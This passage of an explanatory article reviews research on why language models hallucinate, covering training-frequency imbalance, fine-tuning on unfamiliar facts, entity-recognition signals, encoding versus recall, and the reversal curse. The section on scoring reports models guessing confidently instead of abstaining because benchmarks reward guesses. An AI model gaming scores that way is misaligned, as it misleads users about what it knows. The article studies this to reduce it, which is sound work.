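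*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) controls the frequencies directly. The researchers invented 50 pairs of people and further trained three existing models, each with about 3 billion parameters, on 40 sentences about each person. Both members of a pair were linked to the same two institutions, but in opposite proportions. One person might appear 28 times with the first institution and twice with the second, and the other person the reverse. At the lowest setting, every link appeared twice. Neutral sentences made up the rest of the 40, so everyone was mentioned equally often.

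The test prompt included both people's biographies, and both mentioned the institution named in the question, so a different fact determined the answer. Tong and colleagues measured how much more a model favoured the wrong person when the question named the institution that training had linked to that person more often.

| Model | Shift towards the wrong person, equal exposure | Shift at the greatest imbalance |
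|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.232 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.002 | 0.064 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.013 | 0.564 |

The figures are differences in average log-probability per token. At the greatest imbalance, the shift is a factor of about 1.76 for Ministral 3 and only 1.07 for Llama 3.2. The shift grew with the imbalance in all nine runs, three for each model.

The less common link appeared twice at every setting, so its absolute frequency cannot explain the shift. Missing information cannot explain it either, since the prompt contained everything needed to answer. The experiment is good evidence that relative frequency alone can push a model towards a wrong answer. However, it measures a change in preference, and a small change may not affect which answer the model gives. The researchers also adjusted only the last four blocks of layers in models that had already finished pretraining.

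A strong association does not always lead to an error. In a separate test on the scientist questions, Tong and colleagues blanked out key phrases, such as the name of an award, and measured how much the model's preference changed. The change was about as large for questions the model answered correctly (0.50) as for those it got wrong (0.45). The larger difference was in how often two phrases favoured different people, which happened in 19.3% of pairs for wrong answers and 13.7% for correct ones.

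### Training against the imbalance

If common facts displace rarer ones, a developer could try to weaken the common answer as well as strengthen the rare one. *PretrainRL* tests this approach. In its example, the statement that Brand A's shoes are red appears in the corpus a thousand times as often as the statement that Brand B's shoes are blue. During training, a model can avoid nearly all errors by learning that shoes are red and ignoring the brand. It will then get the color of Brand B's shoes wrong, however clearly a user names the brand.

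The method first has the model list its most likely answers to a large set of questions. For each type of question, it collects the most frequent answers and uses them as false alternatives. For example, a model might often answer "Rome" when asked what a place is the capital of. Further training then raises the probability of the correct answer relative to these alternatives, while the model also continues ordinary next-word prediction on the correct statements. Despite its name, the method starts from models that have already completed their main pretraining.

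On PopQA, the test of mostly obscure facts, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, rose from 13.1% to 37.7%. Ordinary further training on the same facts raised it to 30.0%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from giving the model more exposure to the correct answers, which the simpler rarity explanation also predicts. The remaining third came from making the false answers less likely. Without next-word prediction, the preference training lowered accuracy to 9.7%.

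The benefit of weakening false answers varied with the model. For Llama 3 8B, ordinary further training on the PopQA facts reduced accuracy from 23.7% to 13.4%, while the combined method raised it to 50.2%. Larger models gained more, with Qwen3-14B rising from 19.4% to 63.4%.

The researchers trained the models on the PopQA questions, repeated three times, before testing on them, so these scores cover facts that the models had just studied. The results show that the method helps a model memorise a chosen set of rare facts, but not that it would help with rare facts outside that set, such as Tobias's birthplace, or that the models would make fewer false statements if they could decline to answer.

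The researchers also tried using the most popular answers in the dataset as false alternatives, but these worked less well than the answers the model itself produced most often. Counting how common each answer is may therefore miss the answers that a particular model tends to give instead of the correct one.

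## Why a missing fact becomes a confident answer

A gap in the training data explains why a chatbot doesn't know where Tobias Darwin was born, but not why it answers "Shrewsbury" instead of "I don't know". Part of the reason is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate ordinary text, which rarely includes "I don't know", so the model will usually finish a sentence about a birthplace with the name of a town. But developers train chatbots further after pretraining, and could use that training to teach them to say "I don't know".

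Researchers have offered three explanations for why language models often answer when they lack a fact. Fine-tuning may teach models to answer questions whose answers they don't know, tests may reward guessing, or a familiar name may lead a model to answer without knowing the particular fact.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

People or other models write the example answers used in fine-tuning, usually without checking which facts the model learned in pretraining. Some answers therefore contain facts the model never learned, such as the town where an obscure Victorian botanist was born.

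Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that a model that can't learn the fact in such an example can still reduce its training error by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like, such as the name of an English town. They call this an intelligent "blind guess", because it doesn't depend on the particular question. In ordinary fine-tuning, the best blind guess is the mix of answers attached to all the unfamiliar examples. When a user later asks about Tobias, the model draws its answer from that mix.

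To test this, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. One version of the training data spread the correct answers evenly over the four letters. In another, the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. Both fine-tuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even split over all four letters, and the second's an even split between B and C.

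They then used TriviaQA, where the model has to write its own answer. To measure how unfamiliar a question was, they took 12 answers from the model before fine-tuning and counted the wrong ones. They compared three sets of training labels:

- With the correct answer attached to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" attached to the unfamiliar questions, it increasingly said "I don't know" instead.
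- With the same number of "I don't know" labels attached to questions at random, its tendency to abstain did not vary with familiarity.

All three models began with the same pretraining and therefore the same gaps, so the gaps cannot explain why one invented answers and another abstained. The results with random labels also show that training must pair abstentions with questions the model can't answer, rather than just include many abstentions.

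### When fine-tuning teaches the missing facts

The obvious remedy for a gap in training data is to add the missing facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the effects of doing this during fine-tuning. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and questions built from Wikidata.

The researchers first had to find out which facts the model already knew. They asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four sample questions and answers. For each prompt, they recorded one greedy answer, generated without randomness, and 16 answers generated with some randomness. They used these answers to sort the questions into four categories.

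| Category | Greedy answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always correct | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never correct, but some random answers are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | Never correct, and nor are the random answers | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

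A fact counts as "unknown" if the model could not produce it, so some unknown facts may have appeared in the pretraining data without the model learning them.

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. It learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the Unknown ones. The Unknown examples had done almost no harm by then, and removing them made little difference to peak accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had memorised the whole set, and its accuracy on new questions had fallen.

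A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × known facts learned − 8.3 × Unknown facts learned

Both quantities are fractions of the whole training set. If half the set is Unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by about four points. Learning the known facts raised accuracy by about as much as learning the Unknown ones lowered it.

The model also got worse at recalling facts it had answered reliably before. When Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned it only on Unknown facts, its accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions peaked at 95.6% but had fallen to 55.8% after 50 passes through the fine-tuning data. Its pretraining data had not changed, so a gap there cannot explain the new errors.

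Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to produce answers without relying on its existing knowledge. Accuracy also declined on types of question absent from the fine-tuning data, which supports this view. But the long training may also have overwritten some facts, and the fall in accuracy could have either cause. The experiment covered only one model and only short factual questions.

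Replacing the answers to the Unknown examples with "I don't know" reduced wrong answers far more than correct ones. After 50 passes over the half-Unknown set, the model trained without this change answered every question, getting 38.8% right and 61.2% wrong. The model trained with it answered 55.6% of the questions, and 61.8% of those answers were correct, so it got about 34% of all the questions right and 21% wrong. The share of wrong answers fell by 40 percentage points, and the share of correct answers fell by about four.

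Developers can also leave out the Unknown examples, but training only on the facts a model knows best is not ideal either. A model fine-tuned on MaybeKnown facts peaked at 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for one fine-tuned on HighlyKnown facts. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 used such findings to match their fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

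These experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning can lead a model to give a false answer when it lacks a fact. They also show that developers had a workable remedy by 2024, which raises the question of why models kept guessing.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because developers want high test scores, and most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that abstains when unsure will score lower than an otherwise identical model that guesses.

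Suppose a model is 20% confident that Tobias was born in Louth. On a right-or-wrong test, it can expect 0.2 points if it answers and none if it abstains. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model with confidence p can then expect this score if it answers:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The result is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model does best by answering when its confidence exceeds the threshold and abstaining otherwise.

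| Threshold | Points for a wrong answer | Expected score at 20% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (right-or-wrong) | 0 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 50% | −1 | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 75% | −3 | 0.2 − 2.4 = −2.2 | Abstain |
| 90% | −9 | 0.2 − 7.2 = −7.0 | Abstain |

(The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

Guessing can substantially raise a model's score on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and is 20% confident in its guess for each of the others. If it abstains on those 40, its accuracy is 60%. If it guesses, its expected accuracy rises to 68%, but it also gives an expected 32 false answers, which the leaderboard counts the same as abstentions.

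Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including tests of mathematics, science and programming, gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies on a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower under its instructions than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that established tests state the penalty for wrong answers in their instructions. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model may score higher under one choice of penalty and a bold model under another. Stating the penalty lets the same model adjust its behaviour to each test. Some school examinations have long deducted points for wrong answers, as earlier versions of the American SAT did.

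### Does scoring explain the behaviour?

A test score is not a training signal, and OpenAI's article concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The argument depends on developers choosing training methods that raise benchmark scores. That is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues do not measure how much benchmarks influence those choices.

Experiments support the part of the argument about rewards. Kang and colleagues also trained models with reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each answer it tries. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. Abstaining lost 3 points in one version of the training and none in the other.

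On a four-option question that gives 2 points for a correct answer and deducts 3 for a wrong one, a blind guess scores an average of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points. Guessing is better than abstaining if abstaining loses 3 points, but worse if abstaining scores 0. In the second case, answering has a positive expected score only above 60% confidence. As the questions became less familiar, the model that lost points for abstaining guessed more often, while the other abstained more often. Rewards used in training can therefore determine whether a model guesses or abstains when it lacks a fact.

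Kalai and colleagues argue that adding penalties for false answers to a few hallucination tests is not enough. Those tests already exist, but they have little influence beside hundreds that reward guessing, so the others need to change too. Search does not eliminate the problem, they argue, because a right-or-wrong test still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

A model does not have to be very capable to know its limits. In an example from OpenAI's article, a small model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in that language, while a model that knows some Māori has the harder task of deciding whether it knows enough to answer.

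Harm is more difficult to build into a score. A wrong birthday in a pub quiz matters less than a wrong drug dose, but a score could penalize both equally. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty depends on how the model is used, but argue that a stated, somewhat arbitrary threshold is better than none.

Scoring also can't fully explain why models differ so much. Developers compete on many of the same benchmarks, yet how often models gave answers about invented things in *PhantomBench* varied tenfold. At most, the benchmarks create a common pressure that developers resist to different degrees.

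Some scoring has begun to change. In version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a widely followed ranking of models, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on its factual recall test and another 5% to avoiding hallucination. If the hallucination part is scored as 100% minus the hallucination rate, the model that knows 60 of 100 answers would earn 11 of the 15 available points by abstaining on the other 40, but only 6.8 by guessing on them. However, the test makes up just 15% of the index, which also includes coding tasks judged by whether a maintainer would accept the result.

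Artificial Analysis' Decision Index includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test, and models can decline to answer them. This option reduces the incentive to guess only if declining scores better than a wrong answer.

### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

To abstain on the right questions, a model needs some way to distinguish facts it has learned from facts it hasn't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found internal signals that partly make this distinction. They studied two sizes of Gemma 2, a family of open Google models, and reproduced the main findings on Llama 3.1 8B.

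The researchers asked each model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model gave at least two correct details about it and unknown if every detail was wrong, and excluded the rest. They then used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal state into many separate signals, to find signals that responded almost only to known entities or almost only to unknown ones.

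The known signal became active for the basketball player LeBron James, the film *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The unknown signal became active for Wilson Brown, an invented player, and for the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The signals could separate some invented names from very similar real ones. For 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown signal was also active more often and the known signal less often.

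Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these signals while the chat version of the smaller, two-billion-parameter Gemma model answered questions. When they boosted the unknown signal, the model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Without intervention, the model declined a question about Wilson Brown, but when they boosted the known signal, it invented an answer.

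Removing the unknown signal greatly reduced refusals. Because the experiment changed the signal directly instead of only observing a correlation, this is good evidence that the signal helps cause refusals. However, the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. The boosts to the signal were also about twice the size of the model's normal internal state, so small natural variations may matter less.

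The researchers found the signals using the base version of Gemma, before fine-tuning had taught it to decline questions. Apparently, the model learned to recognise names during pretraining, and fine-tuning connected that ability to refusal. The same kind of signal may explain how Kang and colleagues' model could learn to abstain on unfamiliar questions it had never seen, since it needed something that such questions had in common.

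*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's 2025 study of the internal circuits of Claude 3.5 Haiku, found a related mechanism. The model declined to answer by default, but features that respond to known entities suppressed this default. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, for example, activated these features, which allowed the model to answer.

A model can recognise a name without knowing every fact about the person. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, is famous enough to activate the known-entity features. If a user asks for something about him that the model hasn't learned, those features may still suppress the refusal, and the model then produces a plausible answer.

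*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also suggests that recognition can work without the right fact. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, but changing its entity signals still had an effect.

On this account, a model may be relatively unlikely to give a false answer about a completely obscure person, because its default refusal remains in place. The risk should be greater for someone whose name is common in the training data but whose birthplace is not. More documents about Tobias's beekeeping could make a false answer about his birthplace more likely if they all omitted it, because they would make his name more familiar.

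The *Head-to-Tail* results only partly fit this prediction: GPT-4 gave false answers less often for obscure entities, but Llama 2 gave them more often. A familiarity signal prevents hallucination only if fine-tuning has linked it strongly enough to declining to answer.

Steering experiments show that a misfire can produce a false answer, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use or whether a familiar surname is enough to cause a misfire. A model might treat "Tobias Darwin" as unknown, just as Gemma distinguished "Turquoise Submarine" from the real song, and still answer "Shrewsbury" because its fine-tuning favoured guessing.

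### Accuracy and hallucination in finished models

Test results can separate a lack of knowledge from a willingness to guess if they record abstentions. With the definition of the hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis uses, the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is:

wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Missing and rare facts mainly affect how many questions the model can't answer correctly. A separate factor is how readily the model guesses at those questions.

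The table applies this formula to several models. The SimpleQA figures come from OpenAI's article. Those for late 2025 come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the factual recall test. The others come from Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard and its results for Fable 5.1.

| Model | Test | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
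| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 24% | 99% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 22% | 33% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | AA-Omniscience | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5 (high) | AA-Omniscience | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5 | AA-Omniscience | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 79% | About 57% | About 12% |

On SimpleQA, o4-mini attempted 51 more questions out of every 100 than gpt-5-thinking-mini but got only two more right. It would rank higher on accuracy, but with one point deducted for each error, it would score −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4. The models differ in more than their willingness to abstain, so the comparison doesn't identify what caused the gap in scores, but it rules out a large difference in accuracy.

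Grok 4 and GPT-5, which come from different companies, also had equal accuracy on AA-Omniscience, but GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about ten more questions in every hundred.

A model can know more and still make more errors. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, correct answers rose by 1.8 percentage points, but wrong answers rose by about the same amount because the newer model guessed more often when it didn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis found that its net score did not improve. By contrast, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5's net score was seven points higher than that of Opus 4.8, although its hallucination rate also rose, by 14 points to 50%.

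Google's models changed most. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4, the previous leader, but had a hallucination rate of 88%, no better than its predecessors'. About a year later, Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon. The later test used a revised question set, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the revision is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

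A pure gap theory does not easily explain this result. The rate covers only questions that a model failed to answer correctly, so learning more facts does not in itself lower it. Even if Gemini 4 knew far more than Gemini 3 Pro, it would still have needed to behave differently on the questions it couldn't answer to produce this result.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without broad knowledge, and it could reach 0% by declining every question. MiniCPM5-1B, with only about a billion parameters, had a rate of 1% on the earlier version of the test, the lowest of any model at the time. Accuracy, however, behaves much as the gap and rarity explanations predict. Artificial Analysis found that accuracy rises strongly with size among open models, which fits the evidence that larger models retain more rare facts.

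In principle, Claude Fable 5.2 could eliminate its remaining errors on the test without learning anything new, by abstaining on the 12% of questions it gets wrong. Filling gaps in its training data could also remove errors, but only those where the model lacked the fact. The hallucination rate does not separate these from errors where the model had learned the fact but failed to recall it.

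## Errors on facts the model has learned

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate errors on facts a model never learned from errors on facts it learned but failed to recall. They conclude that the strongest models have stored nearly all the facts in a test drawn from Wikipedia, but can't recall about a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first. If they are right, facts the models never learned cause few of their errors on such material, and good coverage in the training data does not prevent hallucination.

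### Encoding and recall in 13 models

The test contains 2,150 facts, with ten questions about each. One fact is that the Scottish band Love and Money formed with a bassist named Bobby Paterson. Its questions are of three kinds:

- Two test whether the model has encoded the fact. Both supply the Wikipedia passage up to the point where Paterson's name appears. In one, the model continues the text. In the other, a question about the bassist replaces the unfinished sentence.
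- Four test recall without the passage. Two ask for the bassist, and two name the bassist and ask for the band. Each pair has one version close to Wikipedia's wording and one in everyday language.
- Four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

Calderon and colleagues had thirteen models answer every question eight times, both directly and after reasoning. A model passed a question if more than half of its graded answers were correct. It counted as having encoded a fact if it passed at least one of the two encoding questions when answering directly, but it counted as knowing the fact only if it passed all four recall questions.

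| Model | Neither encoded nor recalled | Encoded, but not recalled even with thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 28.9% | 3.6% | 10.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3% | 32.8% | 7.4% | 23.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% |

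GPT-5 had encoded 95.3% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98.1%. Without a thinking step, GPT-5 failed to recall 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26%.

The models failed these questions by giving false answers, not by declining to answer. Calderon and colleagues told them to reply with only a short answer and excluded evasive or partly correct replies from grading. A model therefore failed a question only if at least half of its graded answers were wrong.

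Missing knowledge explains the smallest model's errors well, since Gemma 3 1B had not stored most of the facts. As the Gemma models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while the share of facts they had encoded but could not recall rose. Calderon and colleagues infer that larger models store more facts but are not necessarily better at recalling them. However, the larger models also had more stored facts that they could fail to recall. Direct recall rose from 6% of encoded facts in the smallest Gemma model to 47% in the largest, so recall did improve with size.

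### How much depends on the test

Calderon and colleagues deliberately set a lower standard for encoding than for recall. They reason that a single success is enough to show that a model has stored a fact, whereas real knowledge should not depend on the wording or direction of a question. But the unequal standards would produce a gap between encoding and recall even if both kinds of question were equally hard.

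If a model passed 90% of all questions, and its results on questions about the same fact were independent, it would pass at least one of two encoding questions for 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²), but all four recall questions for only 66% (0.9⁴). In practice, a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others, so the real gap must be smaller.

GPT-5 correctly answered both questions in the original direction for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded. It failed to recall the other 17%, compared with 35% when the reversed questions also count. The reversed questions therefore account for about half of the 35%, but 17% is still a large failure rate for facts that the model could complete in their original context.

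The encoding questions may also be too easy. The passages have a median length of 100 words, and a model that reads about a Glasgow band and its other members has clues to the bassist's name. Calderon and colleagues tried to remove facts that a reader could guess from the passage, and they did not allow thinking on these questions, to make inference harder. Running the same test on facts too recent for the models to have seen would be a more direct check. The share of those facts that counted as "encoded" would show how often the context is enough to produce the answer.

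The figures of 95% and 98% don't apply to facts in general either. The passages come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which Calderon and colleagues chose because models had probably trained on them. They also discarded questions when a web search turned up several possible answers. The test would not have included a birthplace that appears only in a parish newsletter, so the results are weak evidence about cases like Tobias Darwin's.

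### Why rarity still matters

The comparison between popular and obscure pages is more relevant to the long tail. For Gemini 3 Pro, the results for the most and least viewed fifths of the pages were:

| Pages | Facts encoded | Encoded facts recalled directly | Encoded facts recalled with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least viewed fifth | 94.5% | 63.3% | 83.4% |
| Most viewed fifth | 99.5% | 84.6% | 95.9% |

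Multiplying the first two columns shows that the model directly recalled about 60% of all the facts from obscure pages and 84% of those from popular ones. If it had encoded the obscure facts as often as the popular ones, it would still have directly recalled only 63% of them. By this measure, storage accounts for about 3 points of the 24-point difference and access for the other 21.

The unequal standards also exaggerate this contrast, because recall requires four successes while encoding requires only one out of two. If a model passed 96% of questions about popular facts and 90% of those about obscure ones, each independently, the difference would be 19 points in recall and less than one point in encoding.

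Another weakness is that Calderon and colleagues use page views as a proxy for how often the training text states a fact. They expect a direct count to show a stronger pattern, which is plausible because misclassified facts would tend to make the two groups look more alike.

These results are compatible with the long-tail explanation, because models still make more errors on obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 37% of the obscure facts it had encoded, compared with 15% of the popular ones. Rarity may make a fact harder for a model to recall rather than prevent the model from storing it.

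Rare facts may be harder for a model to recall, even after it has learned them, because they probably appear in fewer wordings. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies, facts were harder to recall when they appeared in fewer wordings.

The correlation between document counts and accuracy therefore still holds, but it does not show that a model lacks the facts it gets wrong. It is also harder to justify treating model size as the main remedy, as Kandpal and colleagues did in their forecast.

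### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked the same question in different settings, rather than comparing a passage with a question.

They first asked each question after three sample questions with correct answers, and collected one greedy answer and five partly random ones. If all six contained the correct answer, the model knew it. If none did, they classed the error as ignorance. They set aside everything in between. They then asked the known questions again in four settings:

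- Truthful: an instruction to give factual and precise answers.
- Persona: a request for help in the voice of an invented character.
- Alice and Bob: a story, with spelling mistakes, about a weak student who needs only two right answers out of four to pass a test.
- Snowballing: three earlier questions with wrong answers, such as helium for the element with the symbol H.

Three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Depending on the model, dataset and setting, they got 4% to 24% of the questions whose answers they knew wrong. Snowballing generally caused the most errors, but the models still got 4% to 12% wrong in the truthful setting, where the prompt encouraged accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox in the truthful setting.

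A gap in the training data can't explain these errors, since the model had just given the correct answer six times. The cause is less certain, because the truthful setting also gave the model one sample question instead of three, so the new instruction may not have caused the errors.

The remedy for an error depends on whether the model has learned the fact. Simhi and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt asking for factual answers "regardless of any issues in the text". This corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on facts the model had learned, but no more than about 3% of the errors they had attributed to ignorance, some of which were probably misclassified. When a model lacks the fact, they recommend that it consult an outside source or abstain.

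Different models also tended to get different questions wrong. Among TriviaQA and Natural Questions items that two models both knew, the questions both got wrong made up only 10% to 36% of those that at least one got wrong. If a fact's rarity alone determined whether a model errs, models trained on similar text should fail on many of the same questions.

### Hidden knowledge

Six attempts at a question may be too few to show that a model hasn't learned the answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and found that a model can favour the correct answer internally without producing it in any of those samples.

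"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" measures a model's knowledge of a question by pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one and calculating the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. External scores use the probabilities the model gives to its output, such as the probability of writing an answer or of calling it true. Internal scores come from a probe, a simple classifier trained to judge answers from the model's internal state. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score ranks answers better than any external one.

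One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The two correct and four incorrect candidate answers formed eight pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The model's probability of writing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, while the probe ranked all eight correctly. The fact about BMW seems to have displaced the one about Volvo, but the right answer was still detectable inside the model.

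Across three models, the probe scored on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best external method. The difference ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. Gekhman and colleagues also added the correct answer to the candidates when the model had not produced it. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked that answer above every wrong candidate. Simhi and colleagues' method, which uses six attempts, would classify these cases as ignorance.

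Recovering this knowledge is difficult. Greedy answers were correct for 21.2% of the questions, and choosing the answer that the probe scored highest from 1,000 samples raised this only to 23.7%. The figure would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the samples, but the models often did not generate it.

The probe had an easier task than the model because it judged answers it was given. It could also use clues, such as the word "Volvo" in the question about the bus. A high ranking shows that the model contains information favouring the right answer, but that information may not amount to a stored fact that the model could state under better conditions. The experiment also covered only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four types of fact: spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels.

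### How reasoning helps recall

In Calderon and colleagues' test, thinking let reasoning models recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This supports the view that thinking helps a model recall stored facts, although facts that pass the encoding test may also be easier to work out.

Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20 points for obscure pages and 11 for popular ones, which narrowed the gap in recall between them from 21 points to 12.5. Models not trained specifically to reason benefited less. When asked to reason step by step, the larger Gemma 3 models were more likely to reach the right answer at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to give it consistently.

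Surprisingly, reasoning helps models recall facts even when a question, such as one about a birthplace, has no steps to work through. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested three models whose reasoning they could switch on or off. Reasoning increased the share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once in up to 100 attempts, and in some cases nearly doubled it. It did not help more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones. Experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash suggested two reasons why reasoning helps.

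The first is extra computation. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on a checked version of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. Writing the phrase only once worked less well, so the length mattered. But filler never worked as well as real reasoning, and adding more than about 2,000 tokens of it made the SimpleQA results worse.

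The second is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to reach. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered "Jitari Malla" without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then removed the answer from such lists and gave the remaining facts to the model with reasoning switched off. It still named Birendra, but when given filler of the same length in place of the facts, it named the seventh king. Across the two datasets, these short lists of facts gave most of the benefit of reasoning.

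Reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. A model that begins by "recalling" that all the Darwins came from Shrewsbury may be more likely to say that Tobias did. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of final answers were correct when all the intermediate facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions probably cause errors in both the reasoning and the final answer. The difference was much smaller between attempts at the same question, but it did not disappear.

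Better training might improve this kind of recall. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that by default, reasoning models do not reason about factual questions as well as they can. Reinforcement learning taught them to recall more of the facts they had already learned, which requires no new facts in the pretraining data.

### The reversal curse

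A model may answer a question about a fact in one direction but fail in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named a parent 79% of the time. Given those parents' names and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Cruise when asked for her son.

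The number of relevant documents does not predict this difference. It is the same whichever name the question supplies, because the relevant documents are those that mention both Cruise and Pfeiffer.

Berglund and colleagues could not inspect GPT-4's training data, so they also fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all with the name and description in the same order. For facts trained with the description first, the model was right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, and 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description. For facts trained with the name first, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name when given the description.

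Training the model on more wordings of a fact was not enough for it to reverse the fact when all the wordings kept the same order. The model could reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt, so it had no general difficulty with the logic.

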